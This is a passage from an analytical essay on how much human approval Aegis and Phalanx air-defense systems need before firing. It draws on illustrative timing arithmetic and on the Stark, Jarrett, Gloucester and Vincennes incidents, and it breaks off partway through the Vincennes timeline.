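In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and called for a review every year after that. The memorandum favors faster adoption of AI and calls for systems that people can monitor and correct, but it does not require a human in the loop. As of early December, it is unclear from the public record whether the Pentagon issued the update on time, or at all.

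Much of the argument over the revision is about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, sees the lack of an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon as a gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the term cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. This would change little for Aegis, because Command and Decision has been able to select targets and direct weapons for decades and the system already meets the existing definition. A change to paragraph 1.2.d.(2) would affect Aegis much more.

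In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require ways for operators to supervise a system, intervene and return to manual control, along with records of how the system selected its targets. Aegis already has some of these controls, including its abort button and Fire Inhibit Switch. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. The Arms Control Association was uncertain whether the Senate language would pass the full Congress.

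### Judgment in advance and approval at the last second

Policy thus does not settle how much a person contributes on each setting. Scharre holds that a captain who writes and activates the rules has exercised judgment in advance, and that the computer then carries it out. A crew can take more care in drafting and testing a doctrine statement than anyone can take in the half minute before a launch.

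Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who have studied air-defense systems, are more concerned with what happens in that half minute. They argue that operators have little real control when they get seconds to decide and rely on a picture the machine produces. Critics of air-defense practice point to USS Vincennes, whose captain ordered the shot that brought down an airliner in 1988, and to the Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003, whose crews trusted their automation.

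Their argument applies most directly to Auto SM. An operator who knows only what the display shows about the aircraft adds very little to the rule by approving the shot. But even that operator's presence matters, because a crew that is confused or arguing does not fire. That protects a mislabeled airliner but leaves the ship exposed if the track is a missile.

On Auto-Special, the operator can only veto an engagement. Suppose the friendly jet from the invented example is 12 nautical miles away and approaching at 480 knots when the ship fires, and the interceptor averages 1,500 knots, an illustrative figure. The interceptor would reach the jet in about 22 seconds. In the demonstration at Dahlgren, the missile took a few seconds to disappear after the crew pressed the abort button, so someone would have perhaps 18 seconds to notice the mistake and abort, during an attack in which most of the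 other launches are correct. Bode and Watts's doubts about last-second control are well founded here, but they don't refute Scharre, who relies mainly on the judgment used in writing the rule.

The quality of that judgment depends on how well the captain can predict what will fly near the ship. A captain who activates a statement during an attack, knowing that every friendly aircraft is elsewhere, has a fair idea of what the ship will shoot at. If the statement is still active six hours later, when the carrier's jets are coming home, the captain's decision was based on conditions that no longer hold. The directive addresses this problem by requiring that engagements stay within an intended time and area, but on Aegis the crew has to notice that conditions have changed.

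Neither kind of judgment protects much against a wrong label, though the crew usually has more time to check the label on Auto SM than on Auto-Special.

The accidents cannot show how much last-second approval is worth, because in each one people approved a bad shot or failed to stop one. A shot that an operator rightly refused rarely leads to a public investigation. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could begin to supply the missing evidence if crews reported such refusals and the Pentagon let outsiders see the results.

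## A missile attack on one destroyer, counted in seconds

The destroyer in Montgomery's Naval War College paper is fictional but has the name of a real ship, USS Nitze. At dusk it is heading for Fiery Cross Reef, a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea, on a patrol to show that the United States rejects China's claims to the surrounding waters. The captain has Aegis on human release for this peacetime mission, with the Fire Inhibit Switch off. The tactical action officer warns the bridge of incoming missiles, and the crew sounds the alarm for battle stations with less than five seconds left. The ship launches interceptors, but they are still climbing when several YJ-12 anti-ship missiles hit Nitze at three times the speed of sound.

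Montgomery blames the slow reactions of the people in the loop, but late detection is another possible explanation. The story doesn't give the time when the radar first detected the missiles. If the radar detected them only a moment before the warning, the ship would have had almost as little time on Auto-Special.

### Peacetime restraint and the fear of starting a war

Montgomery thinks officials who insist on human judgment are wrong about how much time a crew will have. Anti-ship missiles have become faster, while crews have more information they could check before firing. The Navy expects crews to trust people in peacetime and the machine in war. But a ship near Fiery Cross Reef, where China had installed a version of the YJ-12 anti-ship missile by 2018, may not know whether it is at war until the missiles appear.

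The officers Montgomery interviewed thought a captain would allow automatic fire only if the ship and crew were in mortal danger. Montgomery doubts that captains can reliably recognize such a moment: "Given the right context, everything may look like a threat, or nothing at all." The paper therefore recommends that captains work out and practice the triggers for automatic fire well before they need them.

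Montgomery also gives the main reason for restraint, which is that China could mistake an accidental launch near one of its outposts for an attack on its sovereignty and respond with force. When the destroyer USS William P. Lawrence passed within 12 nautical miles of Fiery Cross Reef in 2016, China sent three warships and two fighters. Those fighters might have matched an automatic rule for fast, approaching tracks.

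Montgomery leaves this conflict unresolved. The paper argues that crews in such places should trust the machine because they have so little time, but also that the danger of escalation calls for rules of engagement requiring them to trust the human. Its long-term answer is automation that people have better reason to trust. A captain on patrol today still has to choose a setting, and it helps to know roughly how many seconds human approval takes and what the ship loses by waiting.

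### How far away the radar can find the missile

*Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, an article by Johnson, Green and colleagues in the Naval Engineers Journal, lists factors that determine the time available for each step of an engagement, including the speed of the threat, the range at which sensors detect it, the range of the defending weapon, the time people take to decide, and the number of threats at once. The simple arithmetic below shows how these factors combine, using illustrative numbers that don't represent the performance of any actual ship or missile.

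A sea-skimming missile stays hidden for most of its flight because the Earth curves away between it and the ship. With heights in meters, the distance at which a radar can first see it is roughly:

Radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

The 4.12 includes an allowance for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downward and lets them reach a little beyond the visible horizon. A radar 15 m above the water can see a missile flying at 5 m from about 25 km away. Doubling the radar's height to 30 m adds less than 7 km, because the formula uses the square root of the height.

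If sound travels at 340 m/s, a missile at Mach 0.9 (nine tenths of the speed of sound) covers the 25 km in 82 seconds, and a missile at Mach 3 covers it in 25 seconds. These times assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon. Humid air just above the sea can move the point of detection several kilometers closer or farther away, and clutter from waves or a nearby coast can also delay detection.

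Nitze could have even less time in Montgomery's story. The ship was going to pass within 12 nautical miles (22 km) of the reef, which is inside the radar horizon. If the missiles came from the reef when the ship was that close, their entire flight would last about 22 seconds at Mach 3, and a taller mast would not give the crew any more time.

### What each second of delay costs

The crew needs the interceptor to meet the missile as far from the ship as possible. Call the detection distance d, the missile's speed v, the interceptor's speed u, and the delay between detection and launch t. During the delay the missile travels vt, so it is d − vt away when the ship fires. The missile and the interceptor then approach each other at a combined speed of u + v. Multiplying the time until they meet by the interceptor's speed gives the distance from the ship at which they do so:

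Intercept distance = u(d − vt) / (u + v)

With an interceptor speed of 900 m/s, the results are as follows.

| Delay before launch | Missile at Mach 0.9 | Missile at Mach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17.6 km | 9.4 km |
| 20 seconds | 14.2 km | 2.2 km |
| 45 seconds | 8.5 km | No intercept |

The three delays roughly match the times for Auto-Special, Semi-Auto and manual fire in the simulator demonstration at Dahlgren, though a crew in battle could easily need longer.

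Each second of delay brings the intercept about 230 m closer to the ship against the slow missile and about 480 m closer against the fast one. A faster interceptor makes up for little of this. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress et al., 2020), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School that collected published missile speeds, puts the SM-2 at about 1,200 m/s. Using that speed instead of 900 m/s moves the 2.2 km intercept out to only 2.6 km.

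An intercept at 2.2 km would probably fail. In the formula, the interceptor flies straight at the missile at full speed from launch, but one fired from a vertical launcher first has to climb, turn and accelerate. With five seconds left, Nitze could still make an intercept at 2.4 km according to the formula, but in Montgomery's more realistic account the interceptors have barely left the ship. Wreckage from a missile destroyed that close may also hit the ship. To intercept at least 3 km out, the crew must launch within 69 seconds of detecting the Mach 0.9 missile, or within 18 seconds of detecting the Mach 3 one.

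A well-drilled crew could build a track, identify it, get approval and fire within 69 seconds. Doing this in 18 seconds without an active weapons statement looks very hard, at least for a crew that isn't expecting an attack.

Jones and colleagues divided an engagement into 17 steps and simulated their total time. In their hardest case, an Aegis radar detects a hypersonic missile 310 km away, which leaves 1.5 minutes, or about five seconds per step. The simulated defense met this deadline only when automation removed about 97% of the time people would have taken. Because most of the steps follow one another, one slow step could lose the engagement.

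The 97% figure is weak evidence about actual crews. The students had no measurements of how fast people decide, so they took a case in which a slow drone gave the defenders almost an hour and divided that time equally among the steps. They used the result as the human speed, which came to nearly three and a half minutes per step. The crew at Dahlgren did several such steps by hand in less than a minute. But the students' point about steps in sequence doesn't depend on this assumption, since a captain who answers in three seconds gains little if the identification supervisor needed thirty.

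### Eight missiles at once

So far the ship has faced one missile, but attackers have good reason to send more and to time them carefully. In *Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Nyland (1979) concluded that an attacker must make its missiles arrive together to overwhelm good close-in defenses, and considered this a serious difficulty.

Suppose eight missiles flying at Mach 0.9 cross the horizon together, and one officer approves each shot separately, taking 20 seconds each time. The first three approvals come after 20, 40 and 60 seconds and lead to intercepts at about 14.2, 9.6 and 5.1 km. The fourth approval comes after 80 seconds, when an intercept would be about half a kilometer from the ship, and the remaining missiles arrive two seconds later. Even if the first three interceptors all hit, five of the eight missiles get past this layer of the defense.

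To approve all eight shots in time, the officer would have to spend less than nine seconds on each. If the missiles were flying at Mach 3, the limit would be just over two seconds, which is not enough to check anything. A 20-second approval would be workable against one slow missile but too long against eight of them, so Galluch's practice of keeping Auto-Special for saturation attacks makes sense on these numbers.

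A real attack need not be as harsh as this example, mainly because the captain doesn't have to approve each shot separately. A single order to engage every missile in the raid would take 20 seconds, while eight separate approvals would take 160. The single order could still count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, since an operator may select a discrete group of targets. But the captain would be judging the raid as a whole, and a friendly jet returning on the same bearing could end up in the group. Even with automatic release, the ship might not be able to engage every missile at once, because a destroyer's three illuminators might have to serve eight interceptors.

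Warning from another ship or an aircraft would also help. A second ship 20 km closer to the attackers could report the missiles over a datalink about 65 seconds sooner at Mach 0.9, or 20 seconds sooner at Mach 3. A radar aircraft at 7,000 m has a horizon of roughly 350 km against a missile flying at 5 m, which would take 19 minutes to cover that distance at Mach 0.9 and almost six at Mach 3. The aircraft may not detect so small an object at the full distance, but even a third of it would be far better than the ship's own 25 km. A destroyer alone near a disputed reef may have neither.

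Decoys and jammers give the crew another option. Schulte (1994), in *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, examined attacks from 1967 to the early 1990s and found that these measures defeated the entire salvo whenever an alert crew used them. Schulte could confirm only one case in which defenders shot a missile down. *A Flotilla to Support a Strategy of Offshore Control* (2012), which argues for a fleet with more small warships, draws on more than 200 missiles fired in combat and also concludes that ships that defended themselves successfully used means other than surface-to-air missiles. Both studies predate the Red Sea fighting that began in 2023, in which Aegis crews did shoot missiles down.

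Decoys also won't harm an airliner that has been mislabeled as a threat. A captain could therefore let the computer launch decoys automatically with much less worry than if it were launching interceptors, and use the time the decoys gain to check the track.

There is little combat evidence to test the saturation example against. Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet tried the kind of mass missile salvo found in tactical textbooks against a naval force. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that attacked ships in the Red Sea, had not fired large salvos at any target there.

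### When a human check is worth the delay

A simple rule can weigh the time that human approval costs against the wrong shots it prevents. For all the tracks that meet a given doctrine statement, let:

- p be the share that are hostile;
- g be the increase in the ship's chance of survival from firing faster;
- c be the share of wrong shots that a human would stop;
- H be the loss if a missile hits the ship;
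- F be the loss from a wrong shot.

For an average track, automatic release saves pgH by firing sooner at missiles, and human release saves (1 − p)cF by not firing at something else. Human release is better when:

(1 − p)cF > pgH

The two are equally good when the hostile share is p = cF / (cF + gH). Automatic release is better when the share is higher.

The intercept calculation gives a rough estimate of g. Suppose that each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, that the ship needs ten seconds to check the result and fire again, and that only intercepts at least 3 km away count. Against the Mach 0.9 missile, a ship that first fires after 5 seconds gets three tries and stops the missile 97% of the time. A ship that waits 45 seconds gets two tries and stops it 91% of the time, so g is only about 0.06. Against the Mach 3 missile, g is 0.7, because the ship gets one try if it fires after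 5 seconds and none if it waits 45. If the Phalanx and decoys would stop 30% of the missiles that get past the interceptors, g falls to about 0.5.

Combat records offer a rough check on these values. In Schulte's data, missiles hit 68% of the time when the target could have defended itself but did not, and 26% of the time when it did. The gap of 42 percentage points shrank to 18 for attacks after 1982. This gap measures the value of defending the ship at all. Defending it some seconds sooner should usually be worth less, except when the delay leaves no time for any defense. Schulte warned that the analysis as a whole was unreliable for warships above 7,000 tons, which include Aegis destroyers, because most of the victims were small. Wills also points out that none of the ships in the data had Aegis.

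Suppose that a wrong shot is as bad as a hit on the ship (F = H) and that a human would stop half of the wrong shots (c = 0.5). If g is 0.1, human release is better unless more than 83% of the matching tracks are hostile. If g is 0.5, the break-even point is 50%. Near Fiery Cross Reef a wrong shot could start a war, so a captain might set F at ten times H. The break-even points then rise to 98% and 91%, so automatic release makes sense only when the captain is almost sure that a matching track is an enemy missile.

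p depends on the traffic as well as on the rule, because when almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a rule with a low error rate can match more friendly aircraft than missiles. Montgomery cites a ratio of about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile engaged in the first month of the 2003 Iraq war. At that ratio, a doctrine statement that matched every enemy missile and only one friendly flight in 1,000 would match four friendly aircraft for each missile, and p would be 20%. For p to reach 50%, the rule could match no more than one friendly flight in 4,000, and for 83%, no more than one in 20,000.

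Mach 3 at sea level is almost 2,000 knots, and no airliner or ordinary fighter flies that fast just above the water. A rule for automatic release limited to such tracks would therefore match very few aircraft. Missiles this fast also leave the crew only 18 seconds. A missile at Mach 0.9 flies at the speed of a jet, so it is harder for a rule to pick out, but it leaves the crew more than a minute to look at other evidence. The case for automatic release is thus much stronger against supersonic sea-skimmers than against a single subsonic missile.

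Even the supersonic rule may have a low p in peacetime, because attacks are so rare that occasional false radar tracks could outnumber them. An interceptor fired at a false track kills nobody, so F would usually be small, but a Chinese commander who saw the launch from the reef might not know that it was a mistake. After the first missile of a real attack, p rises sharply, and automatic fire can become the better choice within seconds. A captain who switches to it only then has lost the time needed to recognize the attack, and a Mach 3 missile may hit the ship within that time.

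The value of c is the hardest to estimate. It should count the wrong shots people add as well as those they prevent, so it can be negative. Suppose a rule would fire at ten harmless tracks. If people would spare five of those but fire at seven other harmless tracks that the rule would not, c is −0.2. Human release is then worse on both counts, whatever the value of p. There is some evidence that people can add wrong shots. Fogarty's inquiry concluded that the captain of USS Vincennes might not have fired at the airliner if the computer's data had been his only source of information.

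A negative c isn't by itself a reason to turn on Auto-Special, because the crew can still fire at other tracks by hand while a rule is active. The seven added mistakes would disappear only if the crew also held fire when the computer's data gave no reason to shoot.

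## The Phalanx gun: on standby in USS Stark, on automatic in USS Jarrett

Two incidents from before the era of large missile attacks give some evidence of the risks of each setting. USS Stark and USS Jarrett were frigates of the same class. Neither had Aegis, but each carried one Phalanx, the same gun that many Aegis ships carry. Stark's gun was on standby in 1987 when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. Jarrett's was on automatic in 1991 when it fired at a decoy and hit an American battleship.

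### How Phalanx chooses a target

Phalanx combines a six-barrel 20 mm gun with its own search radar, tracking radar and computer, so it can work without the rest of the ship's combat system. In automatic mode, the computer searches for targets, identifies threats, fires at them and checks whether it has destroyed them. An operator can override it to break off an engagement. In manual mode, the computer still finds targets and identifies threats, but it only displays a recommendation to fire, and an operator has to fire the gun. On standby, the gun will not fire until somebody changes the mode.

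Despite the shared name, manual on Phalanx is closer to Auto SM on Aegis than to manual on Aegis, because the computer prepares the shot before the operator decides whether to approve it.

The computer uses the gun's own radar to look for objects that move like anti-ship missiles or fast, low-flying attack aircraft. The exact limits on speed and distance aren't public. Published descriptions of the gun don't mention any check for whether an aircraft is friendly, so the computer could presumably treat a friendly jet approaching low and fast as a target. An Aegis doctrine statement, by contrast, can exclude tracks that the crew has labeled as friends.

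The gun has very little time to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *SHIELDING U.S. WARSHIPS* puts its range at about one mile and its rate of fire at 3,000 rounds a minute. The Exocet, the French-made missile that hit Stark, flies at about 600 miles an hour, so it covers that mile in six seconds. An operator who takes two seconds to react to the recommendation loses a third of that time, or about 100 rounds. According to Kunstmann's Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), the Navy created such systems to respond faster than people can react.

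### Stark's last twenty minutes before the attack

In May 1987 Iraq was at war with Iran and attacking ships in the Persian Gulf. American forces regarded Iraqi aircraft as friendly. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's 1988 article *stark report*, Iraq had flown 330 anti-ship missions in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. On the evening of May 17, an Iraqi Mirage fighter flew down the Gulf toward Stark, which was patrolling international waters.

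Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. The U.S. Navy (2018) released the report with many of the findings and nearly all of the opinions blacked out, but the remaining findings give a fairly full account of what the crew did. The table combines these findings with the Naval Institute's figures for two of the ranges.

| Local time | The Mirage | On board Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 8:50 p.m. | Flying south over the Gulf | The technician who operates Phalanx leaves for the toilet without telling the tactical action officer |
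| 8:58 | 70 nautical miles away | The radar picks up the aircraft at about the time the captain leaves the bridge for his cabin |
| 9:03 | 43 nautical miles away | A radar operator asks to send a radio warning, and the tactical action officer answers, "No, wait" |
| 9:05 | Turns toward Stark at 32.5 nautical miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 9:07 | Fires the first Exocet at 22.5 nautical miles | A lookout reports a bright light, at first taken for a surface contact; the tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
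| 9:08 | Fires the second Exocet | The crew sends two radio warnings, and a sailor goes outside to arm the decoy launchers |
| 9:09 | About 10 nautical miles away | A fire-control radar locks on to the aircraft; both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The crew had plenty of warning about the aircraft. An American radar plane was tracking it, and the destroyer USS Coontz relayed the aircraft's position every few minutes, describing it as an Iraqi aircraft on a "ship attack profile." Intelligence messages that week had warned of the danger of an indiscriminate attack. At about 8:15, the captain, Glenn Brindel, stopped in the combat information center and told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch the track closely.

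Moncrief and the others on watch followed it, but they assumed it would fly past. They had organized themselves to collect data for the report they would have to submit afterwards.

The crew had much poorer warning of the missiles themselves. According to the Naval Institute's article, neither operator of the ship's electronic warning receiver saw a missile alert. One had turned off the audible alarm because it went off too easily and interrupted other work. When the lookout finally called out an inbound missile, the message reached the bridge and a sailor in the combat information center, but not Moncrief.

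### Who could have switched the gun on

Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that the crew had been switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded. Investigators later found that it had stayed on standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual. Their finding is more reliable because they had testimony from the people on watch, whereas Brindel spoke before the inquiry began.

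In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel explained that he kept the gun off automatic because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. This was a reasonable concern, since Iraqi jets passed American ships every day, but it applied only to aircraft that came very close. A radar operator had predicted that the Mirage would pass four nautical miles away, too far for the gun to hit it on any setting.

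Moncrief could have ordered the gun into manual or automatic at any time. Its regular operator was away, but a more senior technician was at a console in the same room. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, came in at about 9:04 to discuss administrative matters and stayed. He had written authority to direct the tactical action officer in an emergency and relieve him if necessary, but did not ask what was happening. Brindel outranked them both, but nobody had told him that Stark now had the Mirage on radar.

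The rules of engagement did not prevent any of this. They required radio warnings to potentially hostile aircraft, followed by stronger steps if the aircraft kept coming. They also included the statement "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Changing the mode of a gun that could reach only a mile would not have been a hostile act toward an aircraft 40 miles away.

Stark's other weapons were no readier. The ship had surface-to-air missiles, a 76 mm gun and decoys, but used none of them. One fire-control radar was on standby throughout. Brindel thought the ship was at a higher state of readiness than Moncrief and the weapons control officer thought it was, which may help explain why he was comfortable leaving the bridge. After the first missile was in the air, Moncrief had to send someone to the weapons control console, where the executive officer was sitting in the chair.

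Stark's crew lost time because it did not recognize the attack and did not have the weapons ready for a person to release, so this was not a simple case of human release being too slow. Six minutes passed between "No, wait" and the first impact, and four between the aircraft's turn and the impact. The sailors at Dahlgren fired by hand in less than a minute, though they had a better system and a much easier task.

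Three days earlier, the crew of Coontz had readied their ship to defend itself without relying on automatic fire. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they radioed the pilot to ask for identification. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. This left the decision to fire with the crew while preserving most of their time to respond. The Mirage never turned toward them and they didn't have to fire, so the episode cannot show how they would have done against an Exocet.

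Automatic fire still works when nobody is paying attention, an advantage that Coontz's precautions lack. Had Stark's gun been on automatic before the technician left his console, Moncrief's mistake about the Mirage would have mattered less. Manual mode would have helped less. The gun could have displayed a recommendation to fire, but the operator's seat was empty, and somebody would have had to see the recommendation and respond in those last six seconds.

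### Would automatic fire have stopped the Exocets?

Stark's Phalanx gun might have engaged the missiles if it had been on automatic, but the ship's heading makes this doubtful. Stark was steering 300 degrees and the missiles came from about 270, roughly 30 degrees left of the bow. On frigates of this class, the gun is mounted toward the stern, on top of the helicopter hangar, so the superstructure blocks its fire forward. According to the Naval Institute's article, the missiles were near the limit of the gun's arc and could have approached along the edge of its blind zone.

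According to the article, Phalanx might have countered both missiles if it had been on automatic and the ship had turned its side toward them. A turn of 60 degrees to starboard would have put them directly to the left of the ship. But Stark held its course from the first radar contact until both missiles had hit. Someone would have had to recognize the threat to turn the ship, so automatic fire would not have fully made up for the crew's inattention.

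The gun's condition is another reason for doubt. It had intermittently failed one of its operability tests, and investigators later traced the fault to a wrongly connected wire in the circuitry that measures the gun's elevation. The fault was still present when Stark sailed that morning. Brindel knew about the problem, but his combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in a mode called Battle Short, and a replacement for the part they suspected was on order. The crew had not fired the gun for training or calibration since March 22, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in an approved gunnery area. None of this proves the gun would have failed, and the Naval Institute found no evidence that it was out of action.

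The article also says that Phalanx began to search even on standby, and that there is no sign it detected the missiles. If that is right, it slightly strengthens the case for the blind zone. The evidence suggests that automatic fire would have given Stark a chance it did not otherwise have, though perhaps a poor one on that heading, and that a turn would have improved it a great deal.

Decoys might have been a better defense than the gun, since they did not depend on its arc of fire. The Naval Institute thought they could have worked even if the crew had fired them very late. Stark's launchers were armed only seconds before the first impact because a sailor had to leave the combat information center to arm them outside, which took about 45 seconds.

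The Navy reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that they would leave the service. Crews who came to the Gulf afterwards knew that Stark had waited and been hit. Admiral Crowe's endorsement to the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* lists Stark among the events in the background to the Vincennes disaster a year later.

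### Jarrett's gun fires at a decoy

On February 25, 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions from waters off Kuwait. Jarrett and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester were among the ships protecting it. At 4:52 a.m., according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, an Iraqi shore battery fired two Silkworms, which are large Chinese-designed anti-ship missiles. One soon fell into the sea. The other flew toward Missouri at 605 knots, 375 feet above the water.

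The ships responded with decoys, including chaff, thousands of thin metal strips that reflect radar. The U.S. Department of Defense's official account, *Friendly-fire Incidents*, reports that Missouri fired one or more bundles of chaff while Jarrett was two or three miles off its port side with its Phalanx in automatic engagement mode. "For some reason" the gun malfunctioned and fired a quick burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. They had lost most of their energy, and all but one bounced off, leaving dents. The other passed through thin metal and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

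That account comes from an inquiry into soldiers' and sailors' exposure to depleted uranium, a metal used in some ammunition, which had little need to establish why the gun fired. "Malfunctioned" could mean that a component failed, or that the equipment worked as designed and the computer mistook chaff for a missile. The difference matters to a captain because maintenance might prevent a component failure, but the computer could mistake chaff for a missile again whenever a nearby ship releases decoys. The Navy's history of Jarrett mentions the missile and the decoys but not the burst, and no public investigation seems to settle the question.

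The Silkworm was never in range of Jarrett's gun, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, so the automatic setting did not help the ship in this attack. Missouri's crew had also switched its four Phalanxes from standby to automatic, and none of them fired. Of the five guns on automatic, only Jarrett's fired, and it fired at the wrong target. Five guns are too few to give an error rate, but they show that the same setting can produce different results on ships a few miles apart.

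It isn't clear whether Missouri's guns should have fired. The Navy's caption to the Naval History and Heritage Command's painting *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* says decoys confused the missile, which crossed close behind the battleship before Gloucester shot it down. Other accounts put the interception several miles away. If the caption is right, the missile may have come within reach of Missouri's four automatic guns, which didn't engage it, perhaps because it was no longer heading for the ship.

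Manual mode would have given an operator a chance to prevent Jarrett's burst, but it is hard to claim more than that. The operator would have seen a recommendation to fire in the middle of a real missile attack, with perhaps a few seconds to decide. An operator who knew that Missouri had just released chaff might have refused, but another could easily have fired.

The incident also complicates the case for releasing decoys automatically, because decoys can draw fire from another ship's automatic gun and are in the air just when captains most want such guns switched on. Ships that operate close together therefore need to coordinate these settings, or at least know which guns can fire toward a neighbor.

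### Gloucester's crew decides in under a minute

While Jarrett's gun was on automatic, people on Gloucester decided to fire on the missile and destroyed it. According to the British commander's official despatch, printed in The Gazette, the ship's radar detected a fast-moving contact leaving the coast 21 miles to the west. In less than a minute, the operations room team judged it to be a Silkworm that threatened the nearby ships and fired two Sea Dart surface-to-air missiles. A Royal Navy commander put the time from detection to launch at less than 50 seconds and said that one Sea Dart scored a direct hit, according to a contemporary Associated Press report quoted on the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island.

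At 605 knots the Silkworm would have needed about two minutes to cover the 21 miles, so the crew spent somewhat less than half of the available time identifying the missile and preparing to fire. The encyclopedia article *HMS Gloucester (D96)* puts the whole engagement, from detection to destruction, at 89 seconds. The article is a weaker source than the despatch, but its figure is consistent with the other times.

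Popular retellings add that the crew had to consider whether the contact was an American aircraft returning from a raid over Kuwait. The despatch doesn't mention any such doubt, so it is unclear how strongly anyone felt it at the time. It would have been reasonable, because a returning jet could have come from the same direction at the same speed of 605 knots. The contact's height may have helped to rule out a jet.

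Each second of delay loses about 230 m against a missile of about this speed, as worked out earlier, so Gloucester would have lost about 10 km by firing after 50 seconds instead of 5. The ship still had enough time because it faced only one missile and had detected it at a good distance. The Silkworm's height also helped, since a sea-skimmer would have stayed below the radar horizon for longer. Fifty seconds might have been too long with half the warning or with several missiles arriving together.

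Gloucester is a better example of human-controlled firing than Stark. Its crew was alert, expected missiles from that coast, had weapons ready, and decided to fire in less than a minute while under attack. But this is a single success, and the same quick decision would be remembered as a mistake if the contact had been an American jet.

### From a one-mile gun to Aegis missiles

Aegis captains face much the same choice as the captains of Stark and Jarrett did. Galluch's practice depends on the crew recognizing an attack in time, as Gloucester's did. Stark's crew had the authority to act and several minutes to do so, but left the gun on standby. An Aegis ship could fail in the same way if its doctrine statements were inactive and nobody took the track seriously.

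Phalanx is a less reliable guide to the risk a missile poses to bystanders. Phalanx endangers mainly what comes within about a mile, although Jarrett's stray rounds traveled farther. A rule that lets a missile fire at targets up to 15 miles away covers 225 times the area, which is far more likely to contain an airliner or friendly jet. Jarrett's rounds dented a battleship, but an SM-2 that reaches an aircraft will probably destroy it. The missile's one advantage is that the crew may be able to abort it in flight, which they cannot do with gunfire.

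The break-even rule from the missile attack example leads to a similar conclusion. Within the last mile, a human delay of a few seconds can take up all the time available for the engagement, so firing faster helps a lot. Few harmless objects fly low and fast toward a ship at that range, so a larger share of the matching tracks should be hostile, at least when no decoys or friendly aircraft are nearby. Both points favor automatic release more for the gun than for the missiles.

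The Aegis destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile in 2024. A captain whose ship has both systems can set them differently. In a dangerous area, the captain could put the gun on automatic and still require a person to approve every SM-2, provided the crew knew where its own helicopters and the neighboring ships were.

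## USS Vincennes, 1988: an airliner shot down on a captain's order

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, believed he was shooting at an Iranian F-14 fighter. Data in the ship's computers contradicted this, but Rogers and his officers relied on what their crew told them.

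The fullest source is the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had testimony from the crew and the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar's measurements and most of the buttons operators pressed. The team could not recover what the three officers closest to the decision (Rogers, the tactical action officer and Rogers's chief adviser on air threats) did at their own consoles, so the investigation depends on memory for their actions.

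### A gunfight under an air route

That morning the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw 13 Iranian gunboats near merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Vincennes sent its helicopter to look at them, and at about 9:15 one of the boats fired toward the helicopter. Rogers headed for the boats at high speed. The Naval History and Heritage Command says the burst was probably a warning, and that Vincennes and Montgomery crossed into Iranian waters, against standing orders, as they closed on the boats. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force, gave Rogers permission to open fire without knowing where the ships were. The ships began firing at 9:43.

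Rogers had reasons to expect an aircraft to join the gunfight. Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a day of fighting with the US Navy in April. F-14s had moved there in late June, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the July 4 holiday. He was also thinking of USS Stark, which had been hit the year before while its crew waited. But Bandar Abbas was also a civil airport. Flight 655 took off from there at 9:47, 27 minutes late, on a route that passed almost directly over the gunfight.

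Three minutes later one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center.

### Seven minutes from detection to impact

Times in the table are ship's time, three hours ahead of Greenwich, and distances are in nautical miles. The aircraft's positions come from the tapes. Fogarty's team had to estimate the times of some spoken reports.

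| Time | Flight 655 | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, over the runway | The radar detects it, and an operator soon labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 9:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Its track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 9:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew sends the first radio warning |
| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
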